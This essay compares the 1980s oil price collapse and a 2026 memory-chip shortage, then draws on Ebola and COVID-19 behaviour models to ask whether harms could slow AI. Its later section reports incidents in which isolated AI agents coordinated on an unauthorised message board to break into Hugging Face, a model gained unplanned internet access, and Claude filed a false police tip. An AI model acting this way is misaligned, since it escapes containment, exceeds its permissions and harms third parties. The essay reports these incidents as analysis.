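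By 1978 demand had recovered and little new oil had arrived, so most analysts accepted the higher price as permanent. After the second price rise, Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum compared ten prominent models under twelve sets of assumptions. No model put the price in 2000 below its 1980 level under any set of assumptions. *Lessons of an Oil Market Analyst* (Lynch, 2019) gives the average forecast for 2000 as $160 a barrel in 2015 dollars. Only three models projected any fall in price by 1985, and all three projected less than half the actual fall.

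The modellers of 1974 overestimated how fast people would respond to higher prices. After several years of slow response, later modellers seem to have concluded that the response was weak, when much of it had yet to happen. Studies of individual countries' recent history found that price had little effect on demand. Comparisons between countries found a larger effect, presumably because countries where oil had long been expensive had had time to adjust. Events in the early 1980s confirmed the larger effect.

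Long-range forecasts also tended to follow the current price. In a regular poll of some eighty organisations and analysts, the median forecast of the oil price in 2000 fell as sharply between 1981 and 1986 as the current price did. Gately thought this was an overreaction and suggested that the price could regain its 1980 level in five to ten years, perhaps longer, but it took more than twenty.

### Why the response took years

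Price elasticity is roughly the percentage change in demand for each 1% rise in price. For large changes, the formula is:

new demand / old demand = (new price / old price)^elasticity

If the price of oil triples, demand falls by about 5% with an elasticity of −0.05 and by about 42% with an elasticity of −0.5. The same country can have an elasticity near −0.05 one year after a price rise and near −0.5 after ten years. Drivers can skip some trips and households can turn down the heating at once. Larger savings need a different car, boiler or power station, and most owners wait until the old one wears out.

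Gately estimated one-year and long-run elasticities for six countries using data from 1950 to 1982. The last two columns show the formula's results if the price triples and incomes stay the same.

| Country | One-year elasticity | Long-run elasticity | Cut in first year | Eventual cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.05 | −0.37 | 5% | 33% |
| Japan | −0.07 | −1.09 | 7% | 70% |
| United Kingdom | −0.15 | −0.54 | 15% | 45% |
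| France | −0.18 | −0.72 | 18% | 55% |
| Germany | −0.20 | −1.00 | 20% | 67% |
| Italy | −0.22 | −0.34 | 21% | 31% |

In the equation for Germany, each year adds 80% as much to the response as the year before. The long-run response is −0.20 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …), or −1.00, and about half of it occurs in the first three years. The long-run figures are rough, and those for Germany and Japan look too large. Oil cost about three times as much in marks and yen in 1985 as in 1970, yet demand had fallen only 20–25% from its 1973 level in Germany and 14% in Japan. Economic growth probably explains only part of why demand fell less than the long-run figures imply.

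New oil was slow to arrive too. Companies had discovered the North Sea and Alaskan fields in the late 1960s, but output outside OPEC grew little until 1977. By 1985, non-OPEC output was 15% above its 1980 level, even though prices had been falling for four years. Producers had already paid for the wells and platforms, so it made sense to keep pumping as long as the price covered their running costs.

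A low short-run elasticity of demand also makes prices jump when supply falls. At an elasticity of −0.05, losing 5% of supply nearly triples the price. Buyers made the shortage of 1979–80 worse by adding 1 to 2 million barrels a day to their stocks.

### Whether conservation did it

Conservation, the popular explanation for the collapse, accounts for less than half of OPEC's loss. Demand for OPEC's oil fell by about 12 million barrels a day between 1980 and 1985. By Gately's figures, a fall in world demand accounts for 5 to 7 million of this, and some of that fall came from the recession of 1980–82. Most of OPEC's other lost sales went to producers outside OPEC, including Mexico, Britain, Norway and many smaller ones.

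*Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s* (Huntington, 1994) gives conservation an even smaller role. Huntington examined forecasts made in 1980 and found that assumptions about economic growth and about supply outside the cartel explain most of the error up to 1986. Mistakes about how demand adjusts to price became a serious problem only after 1986.

However, Huntington explains why forecasters were surprised, not why demand fell. A forecaster who correctly expected a great deal of conservation would not have been surprised by it, even though it reduced demand. A better way to measure the effect of the price rises is to compare actual demand with what it would have been without them. The world economy grew about 2% a year in the early 1980s. If world oil use rose with income as Gately estimates it does in the US, that growth would have raised demand by about 11% between 1979 and 1985. Instead,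 demand fell by almost 10%. The gap is around 12 million barrels a day, about twice the growth in output outside OPEC. This crude estimate suggests that the popular account is right about the size of the saving. But that account is wrong to leave out the new oil, without which OPEC would have lost only about half as much of its market.

"Conservation" is also a misleading word for much of the fall in oil use. In the United States, most of the fall was in heavy fuel oil, which power companies could replace with other fuels. Americans used almost as much petrol and jet fuel in 1985 as at the 1978 peak.

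Policy helped in some ways and delayed the response in others. The US government had held domestic oil prices below the world price, so Americans had less reason to save oil. It removed the controls between 1979 and 1981, which raised domestic prices just as world prices were peaking. A 1975 law had already required carmakers to roughly double the fuel economy of new cars by 1985. Deman considers fuel taxes and efficiency standards the more lasting influence, since oil demand in rich countries grew only about 0.5% a year after 1981, even when oil was cheap. Some governments outside OPEC held back production or taxed it heavily because they expected prices to keep rising. The economist Morris Adelman, commenting on Gately's paper, noted that many reversed these policies once prices fell.

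### Saudi Arabia stops holding back

OPEC met whatever demand other producers did not, so any change in the market had a magnified effect on its sales. If a group supplies 40% of a market and its competitors keep producing as before, a 5% fall in total demand cuts the group's sales by 12.5%. Shortly before prices collapsed, Douglas Bohi wrote in the magazine Resources that OPEC's revenue had dropped from $250 billion in 1981 to $150 billion in 1984, and that its members were discounting prices and exceeding their quotas. He still expected OPEC to adjust gradually.

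By the third quarter of 1985 Saudi Arabia was producing 2.5 million barrels a day, a quarter of its 1980 peak. It then stopped restricting output and offered refiners a price based on what their products sold for, minus a guaranteed margin, so they could buy more without risking a loss. By the second quarter of 1986 it was selling 4.7 million barrels a day. The price had halved but Saudi sales had nearly doubled, so the kingdom lost little revenue. Most other OPEC members had less spare capacity and lost far more.

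In Gately's model, keeping the price at $26 a barrel would have required Saudi Arabia and its neighbours to hold down output well into the 1990s. They would have earned about as much in 1986 at $18, and more over the next few years, but almost 20% less at $10. The July 1986 price of $12 was therefore too low even for them, and OPEC agreed in August to cut output again.

Saudi Arabia and its neighbours raised output by nearly 3 million barrels a day, or 5% of world demand of about 60 million. At an elasticity of −0.07, the one-year figure for Japan, that increase is enough to halve the price, though another economist, Robert Pindyck, doubted that it could have done so.

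The Saudi decision triggered the collapse and determined its timing, but the underlying cause was a decade of fuel switching, efficiency gains and drilling. When OPEC reversed the decision, the price only partly recovered. Physical scarcity had little to do with the rise or the fall. Adelman saw no sign that the cost of adding capacity in OPEC countries had risen during the 1970s, and estimated the competitive market price at about $5.

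### Memory prices in 2026

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of phones, computers and servers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 369% from a year earlier to nearly $200 billion, while shipments, measured in bits, grew about 4%. The average price per bit must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. Supply increased by only about 0.03% for each 1% rise in price, so in the short run memory supply responds even less to price than US demand for oil did.

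AI chips need unusually fast memory because a language model produces one token at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each one. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a single H100, whose memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds, so one user can get at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. When the chip serves many users at once, a single reading can produce a token for each of them, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

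High-bandwidth memory (HBM) raises the limit on how fast data can move between memory and the processor. Manufacturers stack DRAM chips and place the stack right beside the processor, with far more connections than ordinary memory has. *AI Is Not a Cycle*, by tspasemiconductor, describes memory bandwidth as a tighter limit on AI than computing power.

A gigabit of HBM takes up about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, so each extra gigabit of HBM displaces about three gigabits of ordinary DRAM. AI agents have added to the shortage of ordinary DRAM because they run programs and search for information on general-purpose servers, which use it. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, but its share of total DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary DRAM grew faster.

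### Why more memory takes so long

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make over 90% of the world's DRAM. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that a new factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. Converting existing production lines is slow too. Mike Howard, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, says manufacturers also have to divide their capital between DRAM and flash memory, which stores files. Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry* reports that HBM also needs advanced packaging, where capacity has not kept up with demand from AI.

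Memory makers were also slow to expand because they remembered the last glut. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes manufacturers as wary of building too much and causing another collapse. It also reports hoarding by traders and large manufacturers, much like the stockpiling of oil in 1979.

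Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* expects new Micron plants in 2027 and 2028, and CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* expects little relief from SK Hynix's new plants before late 2027. Even a two-year wait is long compared with the pace of AI growth. The computing power of AI chips sold doubles every nine months, so it would double almost three times in two years. World oil use before 1973 doubled about once a decade, so the five to ten years that consumers and drillers took to respond was at most about one doubling time.

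In 1985, Saudi Arabia had most of its oil capacity idle and could sell more whenever it chose. No memory maker seems to be in a similar position to end the chip shortage, so prices will fall only when new factories open or demand weakens.

### Who goes without

Phone and computer makers were the first buyers to be priced out of the memory market, and shipments of phones and computers each fell about 20% in a year. Samsung earned a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter, while its own phone business made a loss. Phone makers have to pass the higher cost of memory on to shoppers, who can keep their old phones another year. Cloud companies can earn far more from the same memory by using it in AI servers, and their investors have so far been willing to pay for it.

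Large buyers also protect themselves with contracts. Samsung is putting 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, as Chen reports in *Samsung* (2026). Smaller buyers have to compete for the rest.

Some AI companies are also ordering less memory. Kwon (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, reports that some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM, and North American companies quickly took the supply. The Chinese companies also ordered less flash storage, partly because they could not get enough AI processors to go with it, and North American buyers did not make up the difference. Flash output is due to rise 25–30% in 2027, and the research firm TrendForce expects a surplus and falling prices.

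### Shortage or glut by 2028

The companies that sell memory expect a long shortage. Samsung expects it to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028. Micron's chief executive expects the market to tighten in 2027 and 2028, and Micron has already sold most of its 2027 output, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). The head of Dell, which buys memory, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

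Market researchers mostly expect the shortage to ease sooner. TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 and then more slowly, by 0–5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If prices rose by the midpoint of each quarter's forecast range, they would still be about a third higher at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce expects contract prices for every type of DRAM to start falling in early 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow considerably in 2027, but it expects the market to keep growing until a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, 2026).

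Some investors fear a glut of memory chips. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that this worry stalled a rally in memory shares in July and that a new SK Hynix site could add supply from 2028. TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028* reports forecasts of a surge in Chinese output by then. Chinese producers could expand the memory supply as Mexico and the North Sea expanded the oil supply, although export controls and tariffs may keep some Chinese output from American buyers.

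The sellers know their order books best, but those books can overstate demand because customers order more than they need when they fear going without. Sellers also benefit if customers believe the shortage will last, because those customers are more likely to sign long contracts. TrendForce has less at stake, but its forecasts have changed quickly. On 6 November it expected prices to rise faster in early 2027. By 18 November it expected the rises to slow, and a week later it cut its revenue forecasts. Oil forecasters in the 1980s revised their views in much the same way.

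A fall in prices around 2028 seems more likely than a shortage that lasts until 2030. By then, companies should be opening the factories they approved when prices took off, and once they have paid for a factory, they have good reason to run it even at low prices. Prices would fall further as buyers used up large stocks.

### Whether expensive memory would slow AI

So far, high prices have mainly moved memory from phones and computers to data centres. The computing power of AI chips sold was still growing 2.5× a year in late 2026, even though total DRAM shipments were barely growing.

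Data centres cannot expand for long by taking memory chips from other buyers. CSIS estimates that they will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Taking the rest, and leaving none for phones, cars or home computers, would give them a one-time increase of about 43%.

Memory is also using up money that would otherwise buy processors and buildings. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that large cloud companies would raise capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share would go from 47% to 68%. If they spent $100 in 2025, these figures give:

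| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $198 | $297 |
| Memory | $93 | $202 |
| Everything else | $105 | $95 |

Spending on everything except memory would fall by about a tenth. If chips' computing power per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the computing power these companies buy would grow by about a third in 2027, instead of 2.5×. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because TrendForce has lowered its memory forecasts since August. But even a milder version of this scenario would substantially slow chip sales.

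Any slowdown from the memory chip shortage would probably last a few years at most. AI companies can adapt faster than oil users could, because they can make much of the saving in software. For example, storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the memory needed for parameters and the time taken to read them, though it makes the model somewhat less accurate. Data centres also replace their equipment much more often than countries replace power stations. Cheap oil after 1986 encouraged people to use more of it, and cheap memory would probably encourage more use of AI.

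However, falling memory prices would not necessarily mean that AI could speed up again. TrendForce's forecast for 2028 depends partly on slower growth in server shipments. If prices fall while shipments to data centres rise quickly, new factories will have relieved the shortage, but if they fall because cloud companies are ordering less, AI investment will already have slowed for some other reason.

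## Ebola and COVID-19, and responses to AI harms

Like a shortage, an epidemic makes people change their behaviour, but they do it to avoid dying rather than to save money, and they can do it within days. In the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and the first months of COVID-19, infections stopped growing long before the viruses had run out of people to infect. AI systems caused visible harm in 2026, and two leading AI companies changed their practices as a result. Whether fear could slow AI as it slowed those epidemics depends largely on whether the people harmed are the ones who can cut back.

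### How an epidemic uses up susceptible people

The basic epidemic model sorts people into those who can still catch the disease (susceptible), those who can pass it on (infectious), and those who have recovered or died. If S and I are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, then:

dI/dt = γI × (R₀S − 1)

Here 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious. R₀, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. Early on, S is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially. They keep growing as long as R₀ times S is greater than 1.

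If R₀ is 3, infections peak when two-thirds of the population has caught the disease. After the peak, each case causes fewer than one new case on average, but infections continue until about 94% of the population has caught it.

This is a resource limit, because each infection uses up one of the susceptible people the virus needs. It slows the epidemic even if nobody does anything about it. If an epidemic peaks after infecting far fewer people than the model predicts, something else must have stopped it.

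### The forecast of 1.4 million Ebola cases

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. Guinea reported 49 cases in March 2014, and by the end of August, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685. In September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. They multiplied this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave 1.4 million.

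The three countries reported 28,610 cases over the whole epidemic, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). The projection for two of them was 19 times that total.

Early estimates of Ebola's reproduction number were 1.5 to 2.5, so in the basic model infections would have peaked after 33% to 60% of the population had caught the disease. Liberia and Sierra Leone together had about 10.4 million people. Even if all 28,610 recorded cases had occurred in those two countries, and the true number was 2.5 times as high, fewer than 1% of their people would have caught Ebola, so the countries as a whole did not run out of susceptible people.

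The forecast did well over short periods. Meltzer and colleagues' figures for both countries were within 10% of the reported totals about two weeks after the last data they used. They warned that changes in burials or in contact with the sick could alter the trend, and that it might be better to project only about three months ahead. The figure of 550,000 was a projection nearly five months ahead.

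They also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units, or in other settings that reduced transmission, by late December. In one scenario, starting the expansion of treatment a month after 23 September, rather than on that date, raised the peak from 1,335 to 4,178 cases a day. Cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days, so they could double about one and a half times in a month.

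### Treatment beds, burials and trust

The best evidence on what made the epidemic decline comes from Lofa County in northern Liberia, which had 466 confirmed and probable cases. In *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017) used admissions records to estimate how transmission changed there from week to week. The county's treatment centre had 10 beds but at times in July held up to 40 patients. A new centre with 100 beds opened beside it on 10 August. Cases peaked two weeks later and fell to zero by early November.

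People's attitudes also changed. In July, violence forced a health team to leave one community, and many residents had earlier doubted that Ebola was present. The new centre let families see patients from a safe distance, and recovered patients visited villages with health workers. Funk and colleagues estimate that the share of patients seeking care rose from 36% in June to 87% in October. Much of the rise seems to have come before the main health campaign, so fear and experience probably contributed alongside persuasion.

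They then reran the epidemic without some of these changes:

| Scenario for Lofa County | Cases compared with the actual epidemic | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only 10 beds | 4.7 times as many | 1.1 to 59 |
| Only 40 beds | 1.4 times as many | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| No rise in care-seeking | 1.9 times as many | 1.0 to 109 |

The intervals are too wide to show whether beds or changes in behaviour prevented more infections. The two also depended on each other, because beds could prevent infections only if patients came to use them, and patients who found the centre full went back to their families. The model also assumed that care-seeking could change in only one direction during the outbreak.

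Elsewhere, estimates of the effect of treatment are large. LSHTM, a public health school in London, reports that extra beds in Sierra Leone prevented about 57,000 reported and unreported cases, and that opening them a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, CDC's review of its own work, cites an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented about 9,100 cases in Liberia in just over five weeks. These estimates depend on how fast the epidemic would have grown without these measures, which the forecasts got wrong.

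Burials spread Ebola because relatives traditionally washed and touched the body. *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial* reports that Red Cross teams carried out 47,505 safe burials, and that laboratories confirmed Ebola in 2,205 of the bodies. The teams buried many people who had died of other causes because they could not wait to find out which bodies were infected. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* reports that cases in Monrovia, the capital, fell shortly after large numbers of patients were isolated and bodies were promptly removed. It concludes that no single factor explains the country's success.

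Much of the most visible foreign aid came too late. The United States planned 17 field hospitals in Liberia and built 11. The military newspaper Stars and Stripes, citing the New York Times, reported that those 11 treated 28 Ebola patients in total and that nine of the hospitals never had a patient. But Michigan Public's *The U.S. Helped Beat Back Ebola* (2015) describes American help with transport as critical, because airlines and ports were cutting Liberia off. Mobile laboratories also reduced the wait for a diagnosis from days to hours.

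### Whether the forecast was wrong or prevented itself

CDC's *Questions and Answers* (January 2015) explained that its September estimates had described what could happen if nobody acted, and that many people had since acted. This is a fair description, but it makes the forecast very hard to test, because the same gap between projection and outcome would appear if the projection had been far too high from the start.

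The models did have a common flaw. They left out randomness and were fitted to the running total of cases, a practice that King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) criticised in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. The method assumes that errors are independent, but an error in one week's count stays in every later total. Running totals are also smooth, which makes a model seem to fit better than it does. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the true R₀ 99% of the time contained it only about 25% of the time.

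This explains why forecasters were overconfident, but not why their forecasts were too high, since estimates of R₀ in the same simulations were about right on average. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) found that 18 of 22 published forecasts that assumed no change in the response were too high.

A more likely cause is the assumption that growth would stay exponential. Chowell and colleagues found that within districts, growth slowed after a few rounds of infection. More than 70% of transmission could take place within families and extended families, and an infected household soon runs out of relatives who have not been exposed. So susceptible people did run out locally, though not nationally. National totals still looked exponential because outbreaks kept starting in new districts. The World Health Organization did not publish the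 district figures until November 2014, after the main surge.

People's own caution probably slowed local growth as well. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale response. Cases in Lofa County peaked a month before CDC published its forecast. The forecast cannot have caused either slowdown.

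Chowell and colleagues think the alarming projections probably prompted the international response, and by March 2015 ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. The US government announced its commitments shortly before CDC published its projections, but CDC's modellers had been advising officials since August. Aid that followed the forecast could have made the most difference in Sierra Leone, where cases kept rising until late 2014.

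Even without foreign help, the two countries would probably not have reached 550,000 cases by January. But they could easily have had several times as many cases as they did, since the estimates for Lofa suggest that a shortage of beds alone could multiply cases. Once the epidemic ended, it did not resume by another route, because health workers kept tracing contacts until they had stopped almost every chain of infection.

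### When deaths make people keep their distance

COVID-19 spread too widely for health workers to trace every case, so its course depended more on how the general public behaved. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, added this behaviour to the basic model. They assumed that people reduce contact when many others are dying and relax when fewer are:

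rate of new infections = βSI / (1 + (δ/δc)ᵏ)

Here β is the normal transmission rate and δ is the number of deaths per day. At δc deaths per day, people cut transmission by half. The exponent k measures how abruptly they respond as deaths pass that level.

Infections level off when each case causes exactly one more. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, this happens when R₀ equals 1 + (δ/δc)ᵏ, so deaths settle near:

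δ ≈ δc × (R₀ − 1)^(1/k)

Suppose δc is 50 deaths a day in a population of 10 million, as in several of Weitz and colleagues' simulations. The formula gives these plateaus:

| R₀ | Deaths a day if k = 1 | Deaths a day if k = 2 | Deaths a day if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 71 | 59 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 71 |

With R₀ at 3 and k at 1, transmission must fall by two-thirds to stop growth, and people cut it that far only when 100 are dying each day. If deaths drop below that, people go out more and infections rise again. A more abrupt response lowers the plateau, but the formula never brings it to zero. If people tolerate twice as many deaths, the plateau doubles.

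Such a plateau can last a long time. If 1% of infections are fatal, 100 deaths a day correspond to 10,000 infections a day. At that rate it would take 22 months to infect two-thirds of the population, the point at which growth would stop even if people took no precautions.

Deaths are also a late signal. When Weitz and colleagues added hospital stays of 7 to 28 days before death to their model, the epidemic swung above and below the plateau, as growth with delayed feedback tends to do. Longer stays produced larger swings. With the model's latent and infectious periods, unrestrained infections double about every 3.6 days. If deaths follow infections by 18 days, a typical estimate for the first wave, infections can grow about 30-fold before anyone infected on the first day appears in the death figures.

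In another version of the model, people respond to the total number of deaths so far. Because that total never falls, they stay cautious after the peak and infections drop quickly. Whether an epidemic lingers or declines therefore depends on how long people remember the harm.

### People went out again before deaths peaked

Weitz and colleagues compared the model with deaths and Google mobility data from 17 US states up to June 2020. If current deaths controlled behaviour, people should have started going out more only after deaths began to fall. In most states, they did so while deaths were still rising. Washington fitted the original model, and New York nearly did.

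Weitz and colleagues propose fatigue as the explanation, combined with lasting changes that made each contact safer, such as masks. With fatigue alone, mobility and deaths would have risen again until the epidemic ran out of susceptible people. When contacts also become safer, deaths in their model peak once, shortly after the low point in mobility, as happened in most states. They present the model only to show that this combination could produce the pattern. Another possibility is that people were watching case counts or hospital admissions, which would have improved before deaths did.

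Fatigue can also produce repeated waves. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (Mohammed and Alsammani, 2026) models people who withdraw from contact as awareness of infection rises and return as awareness fades. In some settings, the waves continued indefinitely, even though the model had no reporting delay. The long-run level of infection depended on how quickly awareness faded relative to how quickly it built up. The timing of the waves is unrealistic because the model replaces 2% of the population every day, but the result shows that a prompt response may still fail to last.

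### How much legal orders changed behaviour

Government stay-at-home orders explained only a small part of the drop in visits to US businesses in the spring of 2020, though many people blamed them for it. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone location data covering visits to 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by 60 percentage points between the start of March and the middle of April, and legal orders explained only 7 of those points.

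One study compared similar businesses in the same local area under different rules. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the river in Iowa, were not. Businesses on both sides lost most of their visitors, and those under an order lost only slightly more. A simpler comparison that ignored location made the effect of orders look about ten times as large, because governments issued orders at the same time as people became frightened.

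Other details suggest that fear was the main cause. Visits started falling before most orders took effect, and fell further where more people had died. Customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. Visits fell by about 8% when the orders began and rose by about 5% when governments lifted them.

The method could miss part of the effect of policy. If an order in Illinois convinced people in Iowa that the danger was serious, people on both sides of the border would change their behaviour, and the comparison would miss that change. It also leaves out national measures that affected both sides equally. Seven points is therefore a good estimate of the effect of living on the side with the order, but probably too low for the total effect of government action.

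### Why orders could matter more for infections

Studies of infections and deaths generally find a larger role for policy. Jamison, Bundy and colleagues (2021) examined 13 European countries in *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change*. Government closures lowered the daily growth rate of deaths by 14.0 percentage points and voluntary reductions in movement by 9.2, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The study also stopped counting behaviour as voluntary once a stay-at-home order began, so the estimated effect of government closures may include caution that people would have kept up anyway.

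The most effective measures in that study included cancelling public events, restricting travel between cities and closing non-essential workplaces. Stay-at-home rules had a small effect that was not statistically significant. This partly reconciles the results with Goolsbee and Syverson's, because a ban on large events can prevent many infections without much effect on visits to shops.

Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2020), in *Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior*, also found that both private behaviour and policy mattered in US states. They estimate that an early national rule requiring employees to wear masks could have prevented 19% to 47% of deaths by the end of May. Unlike Goolsbee and Syverson, they attribute a large part of the change in social distancing to policy. They stress that their data are observational, and they call for great caution.

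According to *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19*, each case in New York City infected about 3.0 others in the first week of March 2020. The number fell to about 2.2 over the next two weeks as people became more careful, and to 1.4 in the first week of the stay-at-home order. It was below 1 a week later and reached 0.56 in mid-April. Voluntary caution had not stopped the growth in cases before the order, but deaths were rising so fast that people would probably have become more cautious even without the order.

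*Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19* reviews 338 studies. Of those on stay-at-home orders, 79% found a substantial reduction in transmission. Nine found no significant link with illness or death, perhaps because people had already changed their behaviour. The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many studies could have made the same mistake of attributing to the orders a reduction caused by fear of the virus.

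A small further reduction in infections can determine whether an epidemic grows or shrinks when each case infects about one other person. Suppose that caution lowers the number of people each case infects from 3 to 1.1, and a government order lowers it further to 0.95. The order accounts for only 7% of the total reduction. After ten rounds of infection, though, there would be 2.6 times as many new cases per round as at the start without the order, and 40% fewer than at the start with it. Fear could therefore cause most of the change in behaviour even if the epidemic would have kept growing without the policy.

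### AI companies paused and then resumed

The nearest equivalent in AI is a company stopping work because its own systems caused harm. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

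On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. On 20 September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October.

These pauses were short even for a field growing as fast as AI. Eleven days is about 7% of the time frontier training compute takes to double. If both pauses had stopped all training and OpenAI never made up the time, the company would be 25 days behind its previous trend. At growth of 5× a year, that delay would leave its training compute about 10% lower. The real loss was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training.

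OpenAI's safeguards have lasted longer than its pauses. The company said in November that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, continually tests the containment with its strongest models, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In Weitz and colleagues' terms, these measures are more like wearing masks than staying at home, because they reduce the risk from each unit of activity and so allow the activity to return to its former level.

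Anthropic responded similarly. In October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations but kept developing models. In one case, Claude had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, more than half the time METR's time horizon for leading models now takes to double.

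In both cases, the main victim was someone other than the company that could cut back. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, and the false tip wasted police time. OpenAI and Anthropic still had reasons to act, because incidents can damage their reputations and lead to lawsuits or new laws (California sued OpenAI in November). But a company that pauses risks letting competitors get ahead, which a cautious household does not. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to choose safeguards that let them keep training.

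The incidents so far may also have been too mild to show how companies would respond to something worse. Visits to American businesses fell by 60 percentage points when thousands of people were dying, and an AI disaster that killed people could lead companies to pause for much longer. But the plateau model assumes that harm grows gradually enough for people to react before it becomes very large. An epidemic kills a few people before it kills many, but an AI accident might not give that kind of warning.

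### Worry about AI has not reduced its use

Public concern about AI rose sharply and then stayed high. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who had ever used ChatGPT nearly doubled, from 18% to 34%. More than a billion people worldwide now use AI.

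In 2020, by contrast, worried people changed their own behaviour almost at once. Staying away from a crowded shop immediately made a person less likely to catch COVID-19, whereas giving up chatbots does not make anyone safer from an AI-assisted cyberattack or less likely to lose a job to automation. It may even leave a worker worse off if colleagues keep using them. People who fear AI therefore have little reason to slow down alone, though they do have a reason to want everyone to slow down.

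AI harms also give a weaker warning signal. Health agencies published daily counts of COVID-19 deaths by county or country, so people could track the local danger from week to week. No single count covers AI's harms, which range from false tips to lost jobs. People worry about different harms, which makes it harder for them to agree on when to act.

Worried voters can still push governments to act for everyone, as they did during the pandemic. Polls that show concern are therefore better evidence of pressure for policy than of people already changing their behaviour in ways that slow AI.

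### Neighbours who can block a data centre

People who live near a proposed data centre expect noise, and many also fear higher electricity bills or pressure on the local water supply. The benefits go mostly to people elsewhere. Unlike most people who worry about AI, these residents can object to a council or planning board that has the power to refuse permission.

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers in the United States, counted $18 billion of projects that such opposition helped to block between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that it helped to delay. For the following three months, Data Center Watch counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. These totals exaggerate the loss of computing power because they include the full cost of projects that may go ahead later or move elsewhere.

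Some places have temporarily stopped approving any new data centres. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned them for a year. By 2026 many other American towns and counties had adopted moratoria, usually to allow time to write new planning rules, and legislators in several states had proposed statewide ones.

Earlier moratoria outside the United States give some idea of how long such pauses last. Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed about a year later, with limits on their location and power use. Singapore's government paused new projects from 2019 until 2022 because of concerns about land and electricity, then allowed a small amount of efficient capacity. Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, which grew from very few data centres into one of the region's largest markets.

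Moving to Johor was an example of substitution, which is the main reason to doubt that scattered local bans will slow AI much. A data centre for training models does not have to be near its users, so a developer can choose another county, state or country before construction starts. But a large site also needs a lot of power, which limits the choice. Developers would have fewer ways to avoid moratoria if the places with spare power adopted them.

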